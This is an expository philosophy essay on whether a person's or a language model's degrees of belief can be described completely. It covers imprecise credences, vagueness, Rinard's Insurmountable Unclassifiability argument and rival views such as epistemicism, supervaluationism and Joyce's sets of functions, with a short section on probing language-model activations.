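# Complete and partial descriptions of what an agent or a language model believes

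## What would a complete description of someone's beliefs be?

A person's *doxastic state* is everything about her beliefs at a given time: what she believes, what she disbelieves, what she leaves open, and how confident she is. A description of that state can be false, or it can be true but leave most questions about her beliefs unanswered. Epistemologists disagree about whether a description could always avoid both problems, and a similar question arises for language models.

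Susanna Rinard's *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* (2017) uses the proposition that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. Suppose someone thinks this very unlikely. An observer could describe that person's attitude in at least three ways.

In much of traditional epistemology, the observer would say that she believes the proposition, disbelieves it (believes that it is false), or suspends judgement about it. Here "disbelieves" is correct, but it leaves out a lot. She also disbelieves that the top card of a shuffled pack is the ace of spades, yet she would much rather bet on the ace than on the clover, and using the same word for both omits that difference.

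The observer could instead write down a number, say 0.0004, on a scale where 0 means certainty that the proposition is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. A number settles every comparison of this kind, but nothing about the person being described seems to favour 0.0004 over 0.00041.

Or the observer could write an interval, say from 0 to 0.001. This is less committal than the number and much more informative than "disbelieves".

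Rinard distinguishes a description's accuracy from its specificity. A description is *accurate* to the extent that it represents the person as she really is. It is *specific* to the extent that it settles questions about her doxastic state, and *maximally specific* if no accurate description settles more. In the clover case, "disbelieves" is accurate but unspecific, while 0.0004 is as specific as anyone could ask for but probably inaccurate. The two can also conflict in ordinary talk. Someone unsure which channel carries the weather can say "forty-something", which is more likely to be right than "forty-three" but less useful. In the television case, though, there is an exact channel number to look up.

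### Credences and sets of them

The number in the second description is a *credence*, a degree of confidence. In *Precise Credences*, Michael Titelbaum gives an example from his own summer. He doesn't believe that he will go to his office tomorrow, since he may wake up and decide it isn't worth the effort. But he is more confident that he will go than that he won't, so his credence is above 0.5. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence as the rate at which she would bet. That definition had trouble with people whose betting changes from one occasion to the next, and philosophers now tend to treat betting as one of several things associated with a credence.

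On the usual view, a rational person's credences obey three rules. No proposition gets a credence below 0. A logical truth gets 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. An assignment of numbers that obeys these rules is a *probability function*. For example, in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, a person might have credence 1/100 that each ticket will win. The rules require credence 99/100 that any particular ticket will lose and credence 1 that some ticket will win.

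A *set-valued* (or *imprecise*) credence replaces the single probability function with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise probability function and the whole committee represents one person's opinions. In its example, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every committee member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue cover the whole range from 0 to 2/3. The person's credence in blue is therefore the interval [0, 2/3], and so is their credence in yellow. The set is a more specific description than the pair of intervals because it also preserves the link between them: any member who gives blue a probability of *b* gives yellow 2/3 − *b*.

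The way people bet on this urn is one reason to describe beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Many experimental subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Write *r*, *b* and *y* for the probabilities of the three colours. For someone with a single probability function who maximises her expected winnings, the first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*, so no single function satisfies both. A set of functions can represent the beliefs of someone who prefers known odds to unknown ones. The pattern is known as the Ellsberg problem, after Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper. It has other explanations too (perhaps people suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage), and some experiments suggest that it is less common than its reputation suggests.

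An interval may record ignorance of a precise number in the person's head that nobody, perhaps including her, has determined. Readers often attribute this view to the statistician I. J. Good, who compared the core of a person's beliefs to a black box that gives out only rough comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief, however, it is unclear whether he thought the precise numbers inside were real or just a convenience for calculation. An interval may also describe the attitude itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person can be perfectly clear about her own state of mind and still decline to settle on a number because her evidence doesn't warrant one.

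Whether an interval describes her attitude accurately also depends on whether it is meant as a complete or a partial description. The interval [0, 0.7] for the clover is badly wrong as a complete description, because it treats 0.6 as a value she leaves open when she is nearly certain that she will find nothing. If it is meant only to exclude the numbers above 0.7, it is accurate but not very informative.

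### Grain and coverage

"Complete" is also ambiguous. A description is complete in *grain* for a given proposition if it specifies the person's attitude to that proposition as finely as the facts allow. It is complete in *coverage* if it includes all of her attitudes. A description can be complete in either sense without the other. For example, a biographer might list everything a woman believes, disbelieves and leaves open without saying how confident she is of any of it. A decision theorist might describe her attitude to the clover as finely as possible but none of her other attitudes.

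A single probability function, if people had one, would deliver grain and coverage together. Suppose the only propositions in play are that she finds a clover tomorrow and that it rains tomorrow. There are four ways for things to turn out, and four numbers that add up to 1 fix her whole state:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clover | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| No clover | 0.2999 | 0.6997 |

Her credence in finding a clover is the sum of the first row, 0.0004. Her credence in rain is the sum of the first column, 0.3. Dividing 0.0001 by 0.3 gives her credence in a clover on the supposition that it rains, about 0.00033. On the standard theory, her confidence in a clover should move to that number if she learns only that it will rain. Titelbaum explains that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap relied heavily on this way of generating every credence from a table of basic possibilities. Each further independent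 proposition doubles the table, so it quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten propositions need 1,024 entries, and twenty need more than a million. But a full table completely describes her attitudes to the propositions it covers.

All-or-nothing beliefs are harder to describe completely than they seem. Theorists usually represent them as the set of all the sentences a person believes, and they require a rational person's set to contain every logical consequence of its members. This makes the set infinite, because "Vienna is the capital of Austria" implies "Vienna is the capital of Austria or pigs can fly", and endlessly many other sentences could follow the "or". Even an infinite list would omit how a person revises her beliefs when she learns something new, which is what these theorists mostly study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* makes this point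 about lists in general. Two people could have the same list today and revise it differently when they learn something unexpected.

### Vagueness

The definition of grain includes the phrase "as finely as the facts allow", and that limit depends partly on vagueness. In philosophy, a word is vague if it has *borderline cases*. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more carefully would not settle the matter. Better methods can settle other unclear cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, onlookers cannot tell by eye whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index, which settles some such cases. A case that no possible method could settle is an *absolute* borderline case.

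Vague words give rise to the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to make the difference. So two grains don't make a heap, three don't either, and after 999,999 such steps the conclusion is that a million grains don't make a heap, which is false. Each step looks plausible and the logic looks sound, but rejecting a step seems to imply that a heap begins at some exact number of grains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* credits the puzzle to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, and philosophers still disagree about how to solve it.

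Putting a band of borderline cases between the heaps and the non-heaps doesn't remove the vagueness, because the edges of the band are unclear too. Twilight, for example, is the borderline between day and night, but it is no easier to tell when twilight begins than when day ends. This lack of a sharp line between a word's clear cases and its borderline cases is called *higher-order vagueness*. Some philosophers think it is an illusion. Rinard takes it seriously, applies it to degrees of confidence, and argues that for some belief states no description is both fully accurate and maximally specific.

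### Language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of *layers*. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, then transforms each list separately with a small neural network. The model uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Given the input "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs again.

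A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training leaves fixed in the network, and its *activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. In the first phase of training, software shows the model real text and adjusts the weights slightly each time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A later phase adjusts them further towards answers that people rate well. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects the division between weights and activations to an old one between a person's standing beliefs and current judgements. A standing belief, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, persists even while the person is asleep. It would correspond to something in a network's weights, while a judgement she is making right now would correspond to something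 in its activations.

A language model's next-token probabilities are probabilities about text, so they are not necessarily its credences about the world. After "In the nursery rhyme, the cow jumped over the", a model can give "moon" a probability close to 1 whether or not it believes that a cow could jump over the moon.

People have practical reasons to want to know what a model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants, recommends whom to hire, and explains why. An employer would want to check that the recommendation is based on those reasons and not on the applicant's race or sex. Smolin and Wilder (2026) observe in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that evaluators who test models for deception need some notion of belief to define what they are testing for. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very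 different from one that has a war as its goal.

Economists measure people's beliefs by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can look inside a model using a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from the first model's activations. In the experiments of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes mostly gave more accurate estimates of the hidden facts of a game than the models' own statements did. The exception was the secret word in a game called Chameleon, where the researchers had to construct the probe differently.

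*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that neuroscientists use essentially the same technique, called multi-voxel pattern analysis, on brain scans. A scan captures only a small part of what a brain is doing, but anyone with a copy of a language model can read every weight and activation, change one and see how the output changes, then reset the model and start over. Herrmann and Levinstein call this "perfect low-level access", but add that the high-level algorithms remain opaque. So far, researchers' explanations of what the weights and activations do typically cover only a narrow range of abilities, inputs or parts of the network.

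People disagree about whether language models believe anything. On one view that Smolin and Wilder discuss, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Others think belief requires a mind and doubt that models have one. Chalmers suggests a way to proceed without settling this. He uses a less demanding notion, "generalized propositional attitudes", which also covers the states of a thermostat. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, though few would say that it has a mind. In this sense, we can ask what a model represents as true, and how finely.

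## Is there a most specific accurate description of a degree of belief?

Rinard's argument requires considering only your attitude to LUCKY, the proposition that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. Many philosophers would agree that your credence in LUCKY is not an exact number. Rinard argues that anyone who takes this seriously should also accept that your attitude to LUCKY has no complete description.

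### Exact numbers and exact endpoints

Rinard measures your confidence in LUCKY by comparing it with your confidence about coin tosses. For any number *r* from 0 to 1, B[*r*] is the proposition that a coin whose chance of landing heads is *r* will land heads on its next toss. Rinard assumes that you are rational about such coins, so your credence in B[0.7], for example, is 0.7. MC(*r*), short for "more confident", is the claim that you are more confident of B[*r*] than of LUCKY.

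MC(0.9) is clearly true, and MC(0) is clearly false because a coin with bias 0 never lands heads. Somewhere in between, perhaps around 0.0004, neither "true" nor "false" seems right. "More confident" looks vague in the way that "tall" is, and produces the same sorites paradox. Lowering a coin's bias by a billionth never seems to change whether someone is more confident of heads than of the clover, but enough of these steps take the bias from 0.9 to 0.

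Suppose your credence in LUCKY were exactly 0.0004. Then MC would be true of every number above 0.0004, and false of 0.0004 and every number below it. You would be more confident that a coin with bias 0.000400001 will land heads than you are of LUCKY, but this would not hold for a coin with bias 0.0004. An exact credence therefore requires MC to have a sharp cutoff, and Rinard thinks it has none. She thinks even a perfectly rational person might lack an exact credence if their evidence about clovers were as rough as yours.

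A set of probability functions gives you an interval for LUCKY instead of an exact number. But what is the upper end of the interval? Rinard offers 0.0001, 0.00009 and 0.000121 as candidates, and nothing about you favours any of them. It doesn't help to allow sets of values with gaps in them. Any set of numbers between 0 and 1 has a *least upper bound*, the smallest number that no member exceeds, and that bound is just as arbitrary as an endpoint. (Theorists commonly define a person's "upper credence" as this bound, according to Dorr (2023), in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*)

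Sometimes the evidence does seem to supply endpoints. If all you know about a marble is that its chance of being green is between 0.2 and 0.4, the interval [0.2, 0.4] looks like a reasonable credence. Rinard rejects the interval even in this case, but her argument only requires that some cases are like the clover, and probably most are.

### Four attempted repairs

Philosophers of vagueness have long tried to describe words like "tall" without drawing sharp lines. Rinard applies several of their methods to MC and looks for a sharp line in each result.

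According to *supervaluationism*, we could make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some but not others. Here each function in your set is one way of making your state of mind precise. Suppose the functions give LUCKY values from 0.0002 to 0.0006 inclusive. Then MC(0.9) is determinately true, because every function ranks that coin above the clover. MC(0.0005) is indeterminate, because only some functions rank that coin above the clover.

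This has the welcome result that no number is determinately your credence. The odd result is that you determinately have *some* exact credence, because each function gives LUCKY exactly one value. Dorr points out that classical logic lets us say both that no number is definitely your credence and that some number is your credence. Rinard mainly objects that the sharp line remains. MC is determinately true of every number above 0.0006 and of no others, so the line that used to separate true from false now separates determinate from indeterminate. Halpern (2004), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, makes this feature explicit in a formal version of the theory, where "definitely" is not itself vague.

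Some philosophers accept an endless hierarchy in which the line between determinate and indeterminate has borderline cases, the edges of those cases have borderline cases too, and so on. Rinard objects by considering all the levels at once. Call MC(*r*) *absolutely* true if it is true and not a borderline case at any level. On the hierarchical view, for every number *r*, MC(*r*) is absolutely true, absolutely false, or a borderline case of some finite order. That leaves a sharp line between the numbers for which MC is absolutely true and the rest. Adding levels cannot blur this line, because "absolutely" already covers every level.

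Another approach gives each claim a degree of truth from 0 to 1. MC(0.9) might be true to degree 1 and MC(0.0005) to degree 0.6, with a smooth slope between them. The slope removes the jump from true to false, but the degree still starts to drop below 1 at an exact point. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, had already made this point about *fuzzy sets*, to which things belong by degrees. Someone could represent your state of mind with a fuzzy set of probability functions, but there would be no good answer as to which values are assigned by functions with a degree of membership above 0.

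On the remaining proposal, which Rinard finds in work by the philosophers Miriam Schoenfield and Mark Kaplan, if some functions rank the coin above the clover and others rank it below, then it is *false* that you are more confident of the coin, false that you are less confident of it, and false that you are equally confident of both. You have a fourth kind of attitude. As the bias falls, you therefore don't change abruptly from "more confident" to "equally or less confident". But "more confident" still becomes false at an exact point. With the numbers above, MC is true of everything over 0.0006 and false of everything else.

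### Insurmountable Unclassifiability

Each of these accounts has a best status that a claim can achieve: determinate truth, absolute truth, truth to degree 1, or just truth. And each account sorts every number *r* by whether MC(*r*) has that status. Rinard's general term for the best status, whatever it turns out to be, is *as true as possible*. She concludes that the mistake is to try to complete the sorting at all, and she states this as a principle, *Insurmountable Unclassifiability*. Take any set of categories with two properties:

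1. If a number *r* falls into one particular category, MC(*r*) is as true as possible.
2. If *r* falls into any of the other categories, it is not the case that MC(*r*) is as true as possible.

According to the principle, no such set of categories can correctly classify every number between 0 and 1, even if it has infinitely many categories. Rinard says the same principle can be stated for any vague word, replacing the numbers between 0 and 1 with shades for "red" or numbers of beans for "heap".

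When Rinard says that *r* is classifiable as having some property, she means only that *r* has it. Her principle is therefore about what beliefs are like, though the word "classify" could suggest that it is about the limits of the people describing them.

Some numbers are easy to classify. MC(0.7) is as true as possible and MC(0) is not. But Rinard shows that we can't sort all the numbers into three groups: those for which MC is as true as possible, those for which it isn't, and those that are unclassifiable. Suppose we could. We could then put the numbers that are classifiable and for which MC is as true as possible in one pile, and all the others in a second pile. If MC were as true as possible for an unclassifiable number, that number would be in the first pile. It is in the second, so MC is not as true as possible for it. The same goes for every other number in the second pile, so the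 two piles give the complete sorting that the principle forbids.

The reasoning also implies, though Rinard doesn't draw this consequence, that nobody can give an example of an unclassifiable number without contradicting herself. Once we conclude that MC is not as true as possible for the supposedly unclassifiable number, we have classified it. A defender of the principle can still deny that all the numbers are classifiable.

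A critic might accept that the sorting is never complete but object that the phrase "as true as possible" may be vague too, with borderline cases of its own. Rinard answers in a footnote. If it were a borderline matter whether MC(*r*) was as true as possible, MC(*r*) would have a lower status than a claim that was definitely as true as possible, so it could have been truer than it is. It would therefore not be as true as possible, and so would not be a borderline case.

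This footnote matters because a supervaluationist who could have borderline cases here would not need Rinard's principle. Rinard compares her reasoning with the philosopher John Broome's argument for his *Collapsing Principle*, which is about comparisons such as "better than". According to Broome, if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then it is true that *x* is better than *y*. In both arguments, something that looked unsettled turns out to have a definite answer.

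Elson (2014), in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, derives a contradiction from Broome's principle. Imagine a group of ten tall men and one borderline-tall man. It certainly doesn't contain fewer tall men than a group of just ten tall men, and it might contain more, so the principle implies that it does contain more, and therefore that the borderline man is tall. Comparing the same group with a group of eleven tall men implies, by similar reasoning, that he is not tall. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, replies that Broome meant the principle to cover only comparisons formed from an adjective, such as "taller than", and not "contains more tall men than". But he still finds the principle implausible. Suppose that baldness makes a cavalier worse, and that two cavaliers are alike in every relevant way except that one has a full head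 of hair and the other is borderline bald. The borderline-bald man is surely not the better cavalier, and it should be indeterminate whether the other man is better, but the Collapsing Principle implies that he is.

None of this refutes Rinard's footnote, because "as true as possible" refers to the top of a scale, and it is natural to think that anything that doesn't definitely reach the top is below it. But a critic can reply that if it is unsettled whether MC(*r*) reaches the top, it is also unsettled whether it falls short, so Rinard isn't entitled to conclude that it does. Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, defends a form of supervaluationism whose own technical terms are vague at every level, which leaves room for this reply. I think the footnote is the least secure step in Rinard's case for her principle.

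### Accurate intervals

An observer can still say a good deal about your attitude to LUCKY. Rinard proposes a weaker way to read an interval, which she calls the *minimal interpretation*. Roughly, the interval [*c*, *d*] is accurate if your level of confidence lies somewhere inside it. Since that wording suggests that you have an exact level, she replaces it with two comparisons. For a proposition H, [*c*, *d*] is accurate if and only if

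- you are more confident of H than of any proposition in which your credence is less than *c*, and
- you are less confident of H than of any proposition in which your credence is greater than *d*.

Both conditions have to be as true as possible.

An observer who uses an interval in this way makes a claim only about the numbers outside it. One of the numbers inside might be your exact credence, in which case every interval that contains it is accurate. The notation is therefore neutral, and supervaluationists and believers in exact credences can use it just as Rinard can.

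It also means that many intervals are accurate at once. [0, 1], [0, 0.8] and [0, 0.5] are all accurate for LUCKY, and the narrower ones are more specific. Their exact endpoints are not a problem, because calling [0, 0.5] accurate doesn't imply that 0.5 is the exact upper limit of your confidence. Such descriptions can also show which of two propositions you believe more confidently. If [0.95, 0.96] is accurate for one and [0.97, 0.98] for the other, you are more confident of the second.

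Rinard arrived at this reading in her 2013 paper, which was mainly an attack on a different use of intervals. Several philosophers had held that a person with no evidence about a proposition should have the whole interval [0, 1] as her credence in it. Rinard assumed the supervaluationist account of sets of functions and argued that this makes learning impossible in some cases. Suppose that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one in ten is, and you have no idea which. Your functions give "all green" every value from 0 to 1. You then draw a green marble. By Bayes' rule, a function that started at *p* moves to

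*p* / (0.1 + 0.9*p*).

A function that started at 0.5 rises to about 0.91. But 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the values between them still fill the whole range, so your credence is still [0, 1]. It would remain [0, 1] even if you drew four billion green marbles in a row, putting each one back after the draw. Removing 0 and 1 from the interval makes no difference. A function that starts at 0.00001 reaches about 0.99999 after ten green marbles, but however many you draw, the set contains functions that started so low that they are still near 0.

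Rinard's other argument against the [0, 1] view uses urns of marbles. Candace knows that one urn contains only green marbles and knows nothing about the colours in a second, mystery urn. She should be more confident of drawing green from the all-green urn, so no function in her set should give probability 1 to drawing green from the mystery urn, and her interval cannot include 1. She should also be more confident of drawing green from an urn with 999,999 green marbles and one white one than from the mystery urn, so her interval must also exclude every number from 0.999999 upwards.

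Rinard could find no exact endpoints for the interval that weren't arbitrary, so she adopted the weaker reading. In the 2013 version, an observer who uses an interval claims only that every number outside it is determinately not the person's credence. On this reading, [0.00001, 0.99999] is accurate for Candace, and so is [0.000011, 0.99998], which is slightly more specific. Rinard ended the paper with a conjecture that no formal representation of belief can be both maximally specific and fully accurate. By the time she gave a talk on the subject in May 2014, she had a principle from which to derive the conjecture.

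### Why no accurate interval is the narrowest

Rinard argues that LUCKY has no narrowest accurate interval. If it had one, we could forget the others, because a narrower interval contains all the information in a wider one. The short proof below fills in a step she leaves implicit.

Suppose that [0, *d*] were the narrowest accurate interval. Because it is accurate, MC(*r*) is as true as possible for every *r* greater than *d*. Now suppose that MC(*s*) were also as true as possible for some *s* no greater than *d*. A larger bias can only make you more confident of heads, so MC would be as true as possible for every number above *s* too. Then the interval from 0 up to but not including *s* would be accurate and narrower than [0, *d*], which contradicts the first assumption. So MC is not as true as possible for *d* or for any number below it.

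Every number is now on one side of *d* or the other, and Insurmountable Unclassifiability rules out such a complete sorting. If the principle is true, there is no narrowest accurate interval for LUCKY, so an observer who gives an accurate interval can never correctly add "and that is everything".

The result doesn't apply to every attitude. If you know that a coin is fair and your credence in heads is exactly 0.5, then [0.5, 0.5] is accurate and no description could be more specific. Rinard concludes that *sometimes* there is no complete description. But one such case is enough to rule out a complete description of a person's whole doxastic state.

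### The forced march

We could try to find the most specific accurate description by asking a speaker about a series of intervals for LUCKY. The series starts with [0, 1], and the upper endpoint drops slightly each time until it reaches 0. With steps of 0.00001, this takes about 100,000 questions. For each interval, we ask whether it accurately describes her level of confidence. She says "yes" to the first and can't say "yes" for ever, so it seems that her answers must reveal a sharp line. Philosophers call this a *forced march*.

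Rinard replies that the line comes from assumptions about the speaker. People who discuss forced marches commonly make four:

1. Whenever the correct answer is "yes", the speaker knows it.
2. Whenever she knows that the answer is "yes", she says "yes".
3. She never says "yes" without knowing that it is correct.
4. It is always a settled fact whether she has said "yes".

Nobody can know something false, so assumption 1 implies that the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the speaker knows that it is. Assumptions 2 and 3 imply that she knows this exactly when she says "yes". Together, the three assumptions imply that she says "yes" to all the accurate intervals and to no others. With assumption 4, it follows that there is always a settled fact about whether an interval is accurate, which Rinard denies. Each assumption looks harmless, and Rinard thinks that any three of them could hold together,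 but an argument that assumes all four presupposes that her view is false.

The march can go in several ways if an assumption fails. Suppose it isn't always settled whether the speaker has said "yes". She might make a series of sounds that change imperceptibly from a clear "yes" to a clear "no". Or she could announce that a red card means "yes", then show cards that run gradually from red to orange. Now suppose instead that she sometimes knows the answer is "yes" but doesn't say so. She might answer "yes" for a while, then stay silent, then say "no" to the last few questions. As long as everyone understands that silence doesn't mean "no", she can answer one question and not the next without implying that the line falls between them.

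Rinard's principle is strictly about every number between 0 and 1, and a finite series of questions doesn't cover them all. But she clearly means the principle to apply to the series too. If each interval in the series were either accurate or inaccurate, the boundary between the accurate and inaccurate ones would fall between two particular neighbours, and that would be sharp enough to object to.

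### What the argument leaves unproved

Rinard's principle is false in classical logic. Under the *law of excluded middle*, either a claim or its negation is true. Applying this law to "MC(*r*) is as true as possible" for every *r* sorts all the numbers into those for which the claim is true and those for which its negation is true. Rinard accepts this and says her principle requires a different logic.

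A simple check, which is not in Rinard's paper, shows why this matters. The set of numbers *d* for which [0, *d*] accurately describes your attitude to LUCKY includes 1 and nothing below 0. In classical mathematics, the set must therefore have a *greatest lower bound*, *g*, which is the largest number that is no greater than any member. Any number above *g* has a member of the set below it, so MC is as true as possible for that number. MC is not as true as possible for any number below *g*, or that number would be in the set. So *g* is a sharp boundary, and [0, *g*] is the narrowest accurate interval of this form. Under classical logic, then, Rinard's conclusion is false, because a most specific accurate interval always exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

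There could also be no narrowest interval for a trivial reason, different from Rinard's. Suppose MC were as true as possible for exactly the numbers above 0.0003, and we only allowed intervals that leave out their upper endpoint. Then 0.00031, 0.000301 and 0.0003001 would all work as endpoints, but 0.0003 would not, so no allowed interval would be the narrowest. There would still be a sharp line at 0.0003, though, and we could describe it completely by allowing [0, 0.0003]. Rinard claims that no number marks the edge, whatever notation we use.

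She doesn't choose a logic, and the choice isn't easy. Her proof assumes that every number is either greater than *d* or not, so excluded middle has to hold for exact arithmetic while failing for MC. In *intuitionistic logic*, the best-known logic without excluded middle, someone can deny without contradiction that each of infinitely many numbers either has a property or lacks it. But it is a standard result that the same denial is contradictory for any finite list, and the forced march uses a finite list. So the principle needs a different logic if it is to cover the march.

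Rinard argues that her principle is the only way to avoid sharp lines that seem not to exist, which she considers a powerful reason to accept it. She acknowledges that a full defence would need a new theory of vagueness, which she doesn't offer. Philosophers who accept a hidden sharp line, or who would rather change the model of credence, can reject the argument at its first step. And because mathematicians state and prove the laws of probability in classical logic, anyone who gives up that logic will also have to rework what it means for a person's credences to obey those laws.

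## Which views keep a complete description, and at what cost?

In classical logic, the accurate intervals for LUCKY have an exact edge, so anyone who keeps that logic must accept that your attitude to the clover has a complete description, at least in grain. They can still disagree about what the description looks like, whether anyone could know it, and what makes it correct.

### A boundary that nobody can find

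*Epistemicism* is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries and that we don't know where they are. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, gives the example of "neon yellow". For an epistemicist, the phrase applies to an exact range of shades and seems indeterminate only because we don't know the range.

Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, says we don't know where "tall" begins because knowledge needs a margin for error. The boundary depends on how everyone uses the word, and a tiny change in usage would have moved it. Someone who guessed the right height would have made the same guess if the boundary had been slightly lower, so she would be right only by luck and wouldn't know where the boundary is.

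An epistemicist can say the same about "more confident". If your credence in LUCKY is exactly 0.000412, that number completely describes your attitude, but nobody, including you, could know it. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) compares epistemicism to the idea that people always have exact credences but can't always announce them. An epistemicist could also hold that credences are intervals, which would then have exact, unknowable endpoints.

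Epistemicism keeps all of classical logic. But something about you, together with the way people use "more confident", has to make 0.000412 correct rather than a number that differs from it in the fifteenth decimal place. Epistemicists generally hold that usage fixes such boundaries, though they can't show how it does so for even one word.

### A single exact number

A believer in exact credences could try to avoid hidden facts by defining your credence through your bets. In de Finetti's procedure, which *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* sets out, you name a rate *p* and a bookmaker then chooses a stake *S*, which can be positive or negative. You pay *pS* and receive *S* if the proposition is true. If you name 0.8 for heads on a fair coin, the bookmaker can set *S* at £10, and you pay £8 for a bet that is worth £5 to you. If you name 0.2, he can set *S* at −£10, so he gives you £2 and you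 owe him £10 if the coin lands heads. Naming 0.5 is the only way to protect yourself from a bad deal.

Mahtani then tries the procedure on the proposition that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in the cupboard. If you had to name a number, you might say 0.352, but you would pick it on a whim and could just as easily have said 0.353. So there is no single number that you *would* name. We could define your credence as the number you actually name on one occasion, which would give a complete description that anyone could know, but it would only describe a whim.

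Other precise Bayesians treat exact credences as an idealisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their opponents agree, but dispute what is being idealised. Precise Bayesians think we lack exact credences only because we can't compute or introspect well enough, while their opponents think even a perfect reasoner might lack them unless her evidence was also ideal, as it is when she knows a coin's bias. On either view, a number that would be right for an idealised version of you doesn't accurately describe you, so this defence of precise credences is compatible with Rinard's conclusion.

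Carr holds that rational credences may always be precise. She sees nothing absurd in an exact degree of confidence, since finite bodies can have exact quantities such as blood pressure. But she is arguing about what rationality requires, and she grants that imprecise credences may describe real people better. Her argument therefore doesn't show that you have an exact credence in LUCKY.

### Sets of functions

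The philosopher James Joyce represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Mahtani reports that, on his view, the facts about your opinions correspond to what all the functions in the set have in common. For example, you are more confident that the neighbour has some sardines than that she has more than ten tins if and only if every function in your set gives the first proposition a higher probability.

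Joyce thinks some evidence makes any exact credence irrational. Suppose a coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every bias, and you have no idea which bias yours has. If you treat all the biases as equally likely, your credence that 100 tosses will give fewer than 17 heads must be exactly 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts you know enough about the coin to justify such a fine comparison. Carr agrees that you might not know enough, but thinks you can have the exact credence while being unsure whether your evidence justifies it.

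Joyce describes the members of the set as functions that the believer takes to be compatible with her evidence. Carr replies that "compatible" can't mean "rational to adopt", because every member is precise and Joyce thinks precise credences are sometimes irrational.

If the set is meant to be exhaustive, it is a complete description. The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on these models, thought most of them are not exhaustive. According to Carr, he also conceded that an exhaustive set requires "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory". Carr, like Rinard, finds the exact endpoints arbitrary.

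A defender of sets could answer that only known chances can narrow the interval, and that without them it should be [0, 1]. Carr objects that we almost never know the exact chance of anything, so nearly all our uncertain beliefs would get the interval [0, 1]. Even with an ordinary coin, we can rule out a 0.9 chance of heads, but no determinate point separates the chances we can rule out from those we can't.

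It is also unclear how anyone would discover which set a person has. Carr says that there is no standard account of how imprecise credences show up in behaviour, how they work differently from precise ones, or whether people like us can have them. Philosophers have suggested a few signs:

- **Two prices.** Someone might have different buying and selling prices for the same gamble. Carr points out that this is a sign of imprecision only on certain assumptions, such as that people with precise credences always maximise expected utility.
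- **Undecided preferences.** If you are indifferent between two bets, adding a penny to one of them should break the tie. If you are undecided between them, it might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this difference to answer the claim that behaviour can't distinguish the two attitudes.
- **Ellsberg's urn.** The philosopher Katie Steele, whom the encyclopedia cites, points out that the usual preferences can't come from exact credences that a person merely fails to introspect.

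Even if these signs are reliable, they wouldn't reveal exact endpoints. Suppose a person will pay 20p but not 25p for a bet that pays £1 if a proposition is true. If we keep asking her about prices in between, her answers will eventually be as arbitrary as the number she would give for the sardines. So her set would be no easier to know than the epistemicist's hidden number.

Carr's further worry starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that your credences are whatever best explains and rationalises your behaviour. If rational people have to act as though their credences were exact, a set of probability functions adds nothing to the explanation. Hájek and Smithson draw the opposite conclusion from the same view. They argue that a finite person's dispositions never single out one probability function, so all the functions that fit her behaviour describe her equally well. Carr finds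 this argument compelling but denies that it shows evidence ever *requires* imprecise credences.

### "Credence" as a vague word

Mahtani agrees that no particular number is clearly your credence in the sardines, but doesn't conclude that you have none. She compares a credence to a resting heart rate. Your heart would beat at a slightly different rate if you rested lying down in a cool room than if you rested sitting up in a warm one. You still have a resting heart rate, and it is certainly above 20 beats a minute, but its exact value is vague.

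She then applies supervaluationism to the word "credence". Each acceptable way of making English precise assigns exactly one number to every combination of person, time and proposition. As with the supervaluationist reading of sets, you determinately have an exact credence in LUCKY, but no number is determinately that credence. So a complete description determinately exists, but nobody could know which one it is, because there is no determinate answer.

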